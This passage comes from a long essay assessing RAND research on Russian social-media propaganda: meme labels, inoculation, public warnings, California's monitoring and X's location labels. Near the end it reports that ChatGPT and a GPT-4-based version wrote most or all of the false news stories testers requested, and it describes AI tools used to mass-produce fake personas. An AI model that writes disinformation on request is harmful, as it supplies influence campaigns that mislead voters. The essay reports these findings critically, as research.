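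IREX also gave no margin of error and did not say whether it meant percent or percentage points. If half of a group would like a meme, a 17 percent reduction lowers that share to about 42 percent, while a 17-point reduction lowers it to 33 percent. Neither figure measures votes, since a person can leave a meme unliked and still vote as planned.

### Does the propaganda "hit its mark"?

Helmus and his co-authors stated their main claim more cautiously on the back cover than in the title. They wrote there that Russian propaganda works "at least partially" as intended, because it provokes strong partisan responses that may help deepen American divisions.

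The trial could not test whether the memes deepen divisions because it had no unexposed group for comparison. It randomized only the remedies, and even the control group saw Russian memes.

The evidence for the title's claim is instead the partisan split in the control group. But a meme that flatters conservatives will please conservatives and annoy liberals no matter who made it. The researchers could have tested whether the Russians were especially good at this by including American-made memes on the same subjects, but their findings include no such comparison. According to ScienceAlert, participants also rated real and false news headlines, but headlines are too different from captioned pictures to substitute for American-made memes.

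Russian memes would probably have performed about as well as American ones. Most of the people Posard and colleagues interviewed for the fourth report thought the Russian material was American. Software trained on American tweets also tends to group Russian tweets with those of ordinary or politically engaged users rather than politicians. If the memes are interchangeable, Russia is adding partisan material without making it more potent, and how much people see matters more than how they react to a single item.

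The link between emotion and sharing has a similar weakness. IREX wrote that the emotional response "drives" liking and sharing. But a person who already agrees with a meme will both enjoy it and want to share it, so emotion and sharing would be correlated even if the emotion didn't cause the sharing.

Likes are also a poor measure of the harm described in the first report. According to its theory, Russian posts lead neighbors to see each other as enemies. People's reactions to memes from the other side are the experiment's closest measure of this, but the main results for the label concern enthusiasm for memes from their own side. Across the whole sample, the label reduced likes only for pro-US memes, probably the least divisive of the three kinds.

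Self-reports are also less reliable when a meme is labeled, because participants who have just learned that it is Russian may not want to tell researchers they would "like" it, even if they still fully agree with it. Fewer likes would still be useful, since platforms show popular posts to more people, but the meme may have influenced those participants as much as it would have without the label.

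### Source labels and belief

Aleksandr Fisher's *Demonizing the Enemy* (2020) is about this second kind of effect. Fisher had Americans read a negative story about Ukraine from RT, the Russian state broadcaster formerly known as Russia Today, and told some of them the source. The story lowered readers' opinion of Ukraine, and knowing the source did not weaken the effect.

The two experiments can be reconciled because they measured different things. Fisher measured what people thought of a country, and the RAND team measured whether people would endorse a picture. A reader can believe a story's claims about Ukraine while disliking the broadcaster, but pressing "like" on a meme associates the reader with it in front of friends. The topics also differed. Few Americans in 2020 had firm views on Ukraine, so a single article could change their views more than a meme about immigration could.

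Labels have worked better in some experiments on belief. In *State Media Warning Labels Can Counteract the Effects of Foreign Misinformation* (2020), Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross tested YouTube-style labels on election misinformation from RT. The labels reduced the misinformation's effects, but only when they were too prominent to miss. In an experiment with 2,555 people in May 2022, fact-check labels made an outlet's false tweets less believable, but tags identifying the outlet as state-affiliated did not.

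The RAND results may not fully apply to Facebook, because survey participants have been asked to pay attention and may read a label that they would scroll past on Facebook. Facebook users who don't notice the label are in the same position as the control group.

Fact-check labels have an advantage over disclosing the source, because they show people that a claim is wrong. But they are of little use against a meme that makes no factual claim, such as a picture of a soldier with a caption about gratitude. For material like that, the source may be the only thing worth disclosing.

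There is less evidence from real platforms than from surveys. Samantha Bradshaw, Mona Elswah and Antonella Perini studied five state-funded channels on YouTube before and after the platform began labeling them. In *Look who's watching* (2021), they found that likes changed only for RT, whose videos received fewer. YouTube did not assign the labels at random, so something else could have made RT less popular in the same period. But these were real likes, and the result is a reason not to expect the same label to work on every foreign source.

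### When nobody knows the source

To label a meme, someone has to know who made it. The RAND team admitted that it was difficult to say how feasible this was, and suggested that a third party might develop a browser plug-in to unmask state-sponsored content. The plug-in would need a list of foreign accounts, and Marcellino and his co-authors had tried to identify those accounts on Twitter but could not do so with certainty. IREX also pointed out that a post has often gone viral by the time anyone identifies and labels it.

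The RAND researchers therefore proposed two alternatives. Officials could issue a general warning that Russia and other states spread such material, or they could try inoculation, which means showing people a weakened example of a manipulative message and how to refute it before they see real ones. The researchers recommended testing inoculation against Russian propaganda, but warned that the variety of Russian topics would make a study hard to design.

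A doctoral student soon tested inoculation in a survey experiment with 634 people, using disinformation memes from the 2016 campaign. It never made people more susceptible and sometimes made them more resistant. The RAND team had found similarly limited benefits from the video, which helped with some memes and one audience.

Researchers have found it harder to show that such lessons change what people do on social media. For *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (2025), Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues bought advertisements on X (formerly Twitter) to show a 30-second video about emotional manipulation to Americans who had previously shared misinformation. A matched group got a video about how children learn. The researchers found no meaningful change in what people posted or retweeted afterwards.

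Fewer than one in ten of the targeted users saw the video, so the result is not clear evidence that the video failed. But in earlier experiments the same video had repeatedly helped people recognize emotional manipulation when researchers asked them to, so success in a survey did not guarantee a measurable effect on sharing. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) similarly noted that Google had shown such videos to hundreds of millions of people after a test on YouTube, yet little was known about how well they work on platforms where users scroll quickly past headlines.

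The Carnegie Endowment's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024) says that leaders often don't realize "how little is known" about whether the policies experts recommend work. Officials in 2020 had even less evidence. The RAND trial was valuable because it tested two popular remedies on real Russian material, which almost nobody had done.

### Attitudes and votes

Two research teams have looked for an effect on attitudes, which the RAND trial could not measure. Both linked survey answers to Twitter data so they could track people who had encountered the Internet Research Agency's accounts in ordinary life.

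Christopher Bail, a sociologist at Duke University, and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users in October and November 2017. They compared people who had interacted with the Russian accounts with similar people who had not, and found no significant effect on any of six measures of political attitudes and behavior. Those most likely to interact with the accounts used Twitter every day, cared a lot about politics and mostly followed people who shared their views. In PsyPost's *Study finds no evidence Russian troll campaign impacted polarization*, Bail said that people with strong partisan beliefs were most at risk of meeting trolls but are also hard to sway.

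This fits the RAND results well. The Partisan Left and Partisan Right reacted most strongly to Russian memes, but they also had the least room to become more partisan, and such people can enjoy a meme without changing their beliefs.

One weakness of Bail's study is that it began almost a year after the election. If Russian accounts had already changed someone's views in 2016, the first survey would have recorded the changed views as the starting point. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* by surveying nearly 1,500 Americans in April and October 2016 and again shortly after the election. They also checked how many posts from Russian accounts could have appeared in respondents' feeds.

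One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposures, and most exposures were among strong Republicans. In the last month of the campaign, respondents could see an average of about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media. Eady and his colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

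They had expected little effect. Decades of research have mostly found that ordinary election campaigns have minimal effects on how people vote, even though their messages come from professionals with far more money and exposure than a foreign operation has. A foreign operation would need to be remarkably persuasive to do better.

Neither team ran an experiment, so people who saw Russian posts may have differed from people who did not in ways the researchers did not measure. The researchers could also have missed small effects, especially among the few users who saw the most posts. Both teams studied Twitter, while the RAND participants were Facebook users, who may have seen different material. Surveys that follow people for one or seven months would also be unlikely to detect a change that took longer.

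## The fourth report: interviews, public warnings and what became of the advice

For *Countering Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections*, Posard, Reininger and Helmus showed people Russian memes and asked them to describe their reactions in their own words. The researchers also wanted to find out whether an official warning could change those reactions.

The researchers recruited focus groups from volunteers in an earlier experiment, probably the meme trial in the third report. Some groups were for people who liked Republicans and disliked Democrats, some for people with the opposite preference, and some for people with no strong feelings about either party. The researchers also individually interviewed 15 other people, who got their news from different types of sources.

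According to SMA, participants looked at two memes, one slanted toward conservatives and one toward progressives, and a public service announcement (PSA) about foreign interference. The PSA was a general, nonpartisan warning from the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps states protect their elections. Interviewers revealed that the memes were Russian only after participants had reacted to them and, apparently, seen the PSA.

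Most participants had assumed that Americans made the memes. This is striking if the participants came from the meme trial, because everyone in that trial had already seen Russian memes and some had seen them labeled. Most reacted negatively when they learned the source. Posard told journalists at a briefing hosted by the National Press Foundation that "nobody likes a foreign adversary showing up to Thanksgiving dinner" and starting family fights. He added that partisans will happily attack the other side but do not want Russia or China telling them to hate. So the participants' anger was at Russia, and they could resent being used without thinking any better of the other party.

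### Why liking a warning doesn't show that it works

Most participants liked the PSA, and Posard said they appreciated that it came from a government body with authority. It seemed more relevant to them once they learned that they had just seen Russian content. Posard and his colleagues took this as a sign that PSAs "might be effective at preventing foreign disinformation from taking hold".

The finding about relevance suggests the opposite. Participants found the warning relevant after an interviewer had told them the memes were Russian, but nobody tells people that as they scroll through Facebook. They may see a PSA and, a few days later, an unlabeled Russian meme, assume that an American made it, as most participants did, and conclude that the warning doesn't apply to them.

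The sample is also too small to estimate how popular the PSA would be. If 12 of the 15 individual interviewees had liked it, approval in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 96 percent, even if the interviewees had been chosen at random, which they were not. Interviews are more useful for learning how people reason, including the mistake about who made the memes.

Even a carefully nonpartisan warning about foreign interference enters a partisan argument over how much attention the subject deserves. A September 2020 poll by CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, found that 73 percent of Republicans thought the media paid too much attention to claims of foreign interference, while 60 percent of Democrats thought the media paid too little.

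The PSA's generality made it acceptable but may also make it weak. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2024) studied "prebunks", messages that prepare people for false claims before they encounter them, in this case claims about voter fraud. They concluded that the effect came from the substantive information in the message, not from the warning itself. A PSA that warns only that foreign actors are at work contains little of that information.

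To test the PSA, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to see it and others to see an unrelated announcement, then show everyone Russian and American memes without naming the sources. A useful PSA would reduce sharing of the Russian memes and leave sharing of the American ones about the same. Since participants in the interviews could not tell the two apart, a PSA may well reduce both. In that case, most of the posts people learned to distrust would be genuine, because nearly all the political posts they see are domestic.

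Such a test needs far more people than a set of focus groups. It would take about 1,250 people in each group to have the customary 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in sharing from 30 to 25 percent. That is feasible, since Bruns, Dessart and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland for *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*. They compared warnings about misleading strategies with corrections given afterwards, and examined whether the source of the message, and trust in that source, made a difference. The same design could show whether naming the FBI as the source makes a warning more or less effective.

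Researchers can also run tests on the social media platforms people normally use. In *Prebunking misinformation on social media* (2026), van der Linden and colleagues assigned Instagram users to either an inoculation ad or a control group. They then used Instagram's poll feature to ask whether a made-up headline was emotionally manipulative, both right away and five months later. A similar test of the PSA could include an unlabeled meme in the poll.

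### Early monitoring in California

Posard and colleagues ended with three recommendations. Cal OES should collect publicly available information from social media well before election season, to spot trends in foreign interference. Federal and state officials should release simple public service announcements about threats to elections. And Cal OES should work with social media companies to flag the source of foreign political content.

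The case for early monitoring rests mainly on the Twitter report. Marcellino and his co-authors showed that analysts could map political communities and see what each was arguing about. They published only weeks before the vote, which left little time for checking. The report supports starting earlier, but it gives much less reason to expect that monitoring will identify foreign actors, since the researchers could not establish who ran any of the accounts.

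California already had a monitoring office, though not at Cal OES. After the 2016 interference, the legislature created the Office of Election Cybersecurity within the Secretary of State's office and gave it $2 million a year. The news site CalMatters (2020) reported that the office had two staff members, who searched public posts for false claims about elections from any source, saved screenshots in a database coded by threat level and reported some posts to the platforms. Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory told CalMatters that, unlike in 2016, misinformation in 2020 was largely domestic.

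By 2024 Cal OES was doing work similar to what RAND had advised. Cal OES's *2024 Presidential Primary Election Security* (2024) describes a task force that included the FBI, CISA, county registrars and social media companies, and had been coordinating for months before the March primary. Cal OES also wrote that the state was in close contact with platforms to keep foreign actors from exploiting them. It did not mention RAND, source labels or any monitoring of its own, and the state might well have set up the task force without RAND's advice.

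Since then, California has turned much of its attention to the federal government. In May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law to protect voters and election workers from intimidation and unauthorized law enforcement activity. *Governor Newsom signs legislation to further protect California elections from interference* (California Governor's Office, 2026) presents the law as a response to threats from President Trump and his allies. In October the secretary of state held a roundtable on election security, days before the Trump administration sued California officials over claims that noncitizens had received ballots (Trevellyan, 2026, *California elections officials say state is prepared to defend election integrity*).

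Cal OES still works on foreign threats, but its newest program concerns cyberattacks on essential services. The California Governor's Office (2026) announced the program in August and gave as its example a suspected Iran-linked operation against more than 30 utilities in Minnesota.

### Public warnings after 2025

The recommendation to issue PSAs has the weakest support of the three, because only the focus groups and interviews tested how people responded to one. The PSA also left out an idea from the first report, that officials should point to cases where groups with different views had found common ground. In February 2021, Posard advised that a PSA should not talk directly about societal issues. This makes it harder to accuse officials of taking sides, but it drops the part of the original plan that addressed the divisions.

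Federal agencies were already issuing PSAs of the kind RAND recommended, and they continued to do so. The FBI and CISA's *Just So You Know* (2024), published less than three weeks before the presidential election, told the public that foreign actors were knowingly spreading false claims to undermine confidence in the vote. That month FDD (2024), a Washington think tank, urged the government to include estimates of a campaign's reach and impact in such warnings, so that Americans would be "vigilant without becoming fearful". Had officials done this for the Russian political networks that Meta caught on Facebook in 2020, they would have reported an audience of about 54,000, and the warning would have been much less alarming.

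The government soon dismantled much of the organization behind these warnings. On February 5, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, formed in 2017. She wrote in her memo that this would free resources for more pressing priorities and end the risk of further "weaponization". That month, CISA put election security staff on leave and paused its election work for an internal review. In January, Kristi Noem, the incoming secretary of homeland security, had told senators that CISA had strayed far from its mission by involving itself in misinformation.

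The administration mainly objected to officials influencing what Americans could post. That is a serious concern, but running a public service announcement doesn't involve asking platforms to remove anything.

Critics argue that the cuts left states exposed. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, said in April that federal monitoring had protected individual election systems and let all participants see patterns of activity nationwide. In September a group of Democratic lawmakers expressed "grave concern that time is running out" to help state and local officials counter cyber threats and disinformation (McLaughlin, 2026). Meanwhile, Sadowski and Wahlstrom, two analysts at Google, said that the pro-Russian influence networks that had concentrated on Ukraine were gradually returning to older targets.

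Restoring the staff might not restore the warnings' value. Participants in the RAND study liked the PSA partly because of who had issued it. By June 2026, some voting officials feared that the Department of Homeland Security would try to undermine election results the president disliked (Parks, 2026, *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections*). If election officials no longer trust CISA's parent department, a CISA warning could divide the public in a way that it did not in 2020.

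States can issue their own warnings. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Consumer Alert on the Spread of Election Misinformation* (2026) is simple and nonpartisan, and came out four weeks before the state's June primary. It advises people to check claims against independent sources and to be careful with emotionally charged content. But it mainly concerns lies about where, when and how to vote, and doesn't mention foreign actors, so it mostly wouldn't cover Russian memes about race or patriotism.

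### X shows where accounts are based

Flagging the source of foreign content has the best experimental support of the three recommendations, because the meme trial found that labels reduced some reactions, mainly among partisans. The interviews also showed that people dislike learning that content they saw came from Russia. However, content can be labeled this way only if someone knows its source.

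Platforms know more about this than outside researchers do. In November 2025, X (formerly Twitter) began showing the country or region where an account was based. Users quickly found that some popular accounts posing as American Trump supporters were apparently run from Eastern Europe, Africa and Asia.

Some of the locations were wrong. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, admitted that the data were not fully accurate, particularly for old accounts, and X soon withdrew a field showing where an account had been created. Travel can change the location shown, and users can disguise it with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country. The location data may therefore fail to expose professional operators, who have every reason to hide, and may make Americans who have moved abroad or value privacy look like impostors.

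Even when an account's country is shown correctly, it is only part of what RAND meant by a source. The Internet Research Agency's successor had used staff in Ghana, Mexico and Nigeria, whose accounts would correctly show those countries. Accounts run by Rally Forge, the American firm behind the largest deceptive network of 2020, would appear as American. Someone in Bangladesh who posts about Trump may simply want a share of X's advertising revenue.

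X also shows the country on an account's profile rather than on its posts, so users have to open the profile to see it, and those who do are probably already suspicious. In the RAND trial, the label appeared with the meme. X introduced the feature for users generally, without withholding it from a randomly chosen group, so the launch could show who was pretending to be American but not whether readers changed their behavior.

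### The free-speech objection

Flagging is more contentious when the government does it. California's Office of Election Cybersecurity asked platforms to act on posts 31 times in 2020, and in 24 cases the companies removed the post or marked it as misinformation. The law behind the office requires it to "monitor and counteract" false or misleading election information. Because of that wording, the National Law Review's *Is The California Secretary of State Monitoring What You Publish Online?* (2023) called the office a "ministry of truth".

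The objection is that a company will find it hard to treat a state's request as a mere suggestion when that state can regulate it. The person who wrote the post may never learn that an official was involved. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told CalMatters that the state should do this work publicly, and objected to the state keeping people's posts indefinitely.

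Jenna Dresner, who ran the monitoring, replied that the office looked only at public posts and let the companies decide under their own rules. The companies turned down 7 of the 31 requests. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2023, ruling that the state had tried to persuade Twitter and had not coerced it. Rogan O'Handley, a conservative commentator, had sued after the office flagged a tweet calling for an audit of every California ballot.

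The requests may have been careless even if they were legal. Dresner herself said there was "no clear threshold" between opinion and misinformation. When CalMatters (2021) asked for the office's training materials on spotting and defining misinformation, the state replied that it had none in writing. Some of the posts the office had reported appeared to be jokes.

RAND's version is milder, because a label adds information and leaves the post up. The label also concerns who is speaking, so officials don't have to decide what is true, but they can still misidentify the speaker. In the Twitter report's test, more than half of the text samples its chosen model flagged as trolls were genuine. A state agency that acted on such a list would tell the public that some of its own citizens were Russian agents. Publishing every request with the evidence for it, and allowing appeals, would meet much of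 Greene's objection and expose mistakes sooner.

### The 2024 paper and AI-made propaganda

The series reached journalists through the National Press Foundation briefing, which RAND partly paid for, and the Pentagon through the SMA talk. IREX cites the meme trial as evidence for its media literacy work. Some details changed in the retelling. For example, SMA's summary gives the number of accounts in the Twitter report as "630 unique accounts" instead of 630,391.

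Posard and Helmus returned to the subject with two RAND colleagues, Michelle Woods and Bilva Chandra, in *The 2024 U.S. Election, Trust, and Technology* (2024). They concede in a note that the Twitter report had attracted little attention from news outlets or social media users. Yet they write in the main text that the earlier research "identified sources of foreign interference", a stronger claim than that research had supported. They also state that foreign efforts had confused the public and undermined confidence in elections, though none of the four reports measured either effect.

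Posard and colleagues still hold that foreign actors exploit existing quarrels, but here they emphasize the quarrel over elections themselves. They distinguish physical assets such as voting machines, human assets such as poll workers, and reputational assets, meaning public confidence. Damage to one can spread to the others. They cite Gallup surveys in which the share of Republicans confident in the accuracy of elections fell from 92 percent in 2006 to 40 percent in 2022, while the share of Democrats rose from 66 to 85 percent. Most of what they describe from 2020, including the false claims about voting machines, was domestic.

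The fourth report also revises the advice on warnings. It still treats general public awareness as a priority, but adds that exposing particular campaigns "might be the most effective way to warn the public". It gives the example of 2020, when intelligence agencies revealed that Iranians posing as the Proud Boys, a far-right group, had sent threatening emails to Democratic voters. Exposure gives people something specific to recognize, which the PSA did not. The report recommends that trusted nonpartisan experts do some of this work, and cautions that agencies must weigh any intervention against the First Amendment rights of users and platforms.

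Posard and his co-authors expected AI to make fake text, images and audio more convincing and campaigns cheaper to run at scale. They also expected it to help foreign governments without many fluent English speakers hide where their content came from. They finished writing in October 2023 and relied on tests of the models available then. In one test, ChatGPT produced 80 of the 100 false stories that testers asked for, and a version based on GPT-4 later produced all 100. These results show that the models would write propaganda on request, but the test did not measure whether anyone would read it.

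In one of their fictional scenarios, a grainy video appears to show election workers throwing away ballots in Philadelphia. Something similar happened six months after the paper came out, when a Russian video showed someone tearing up Trump votes in neighboring Bucks County. But PolitiFact said the campaign behind such videos was gaining traction with "old tactics", and researchers linked it to an offshoot of the Internet Research Agency.

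Russian operators have adopted AI too. *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), by the FBI and its partners, describes one tool, Meliorator, which creates fake personas in bulk. Another campaign, Operation Overload, adds AI-generated voice-overs to real images. Of 135 of its posts that researchers analyzed, 134 got little attention, according to *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (Oremus and Jiménez, 2025). The campaign can tolerate that many failures because its posts cost little to produce. The remaining post, a fake news video about the US Agency for International Development, reached a wide audience through Elon Musk, who reposted it.
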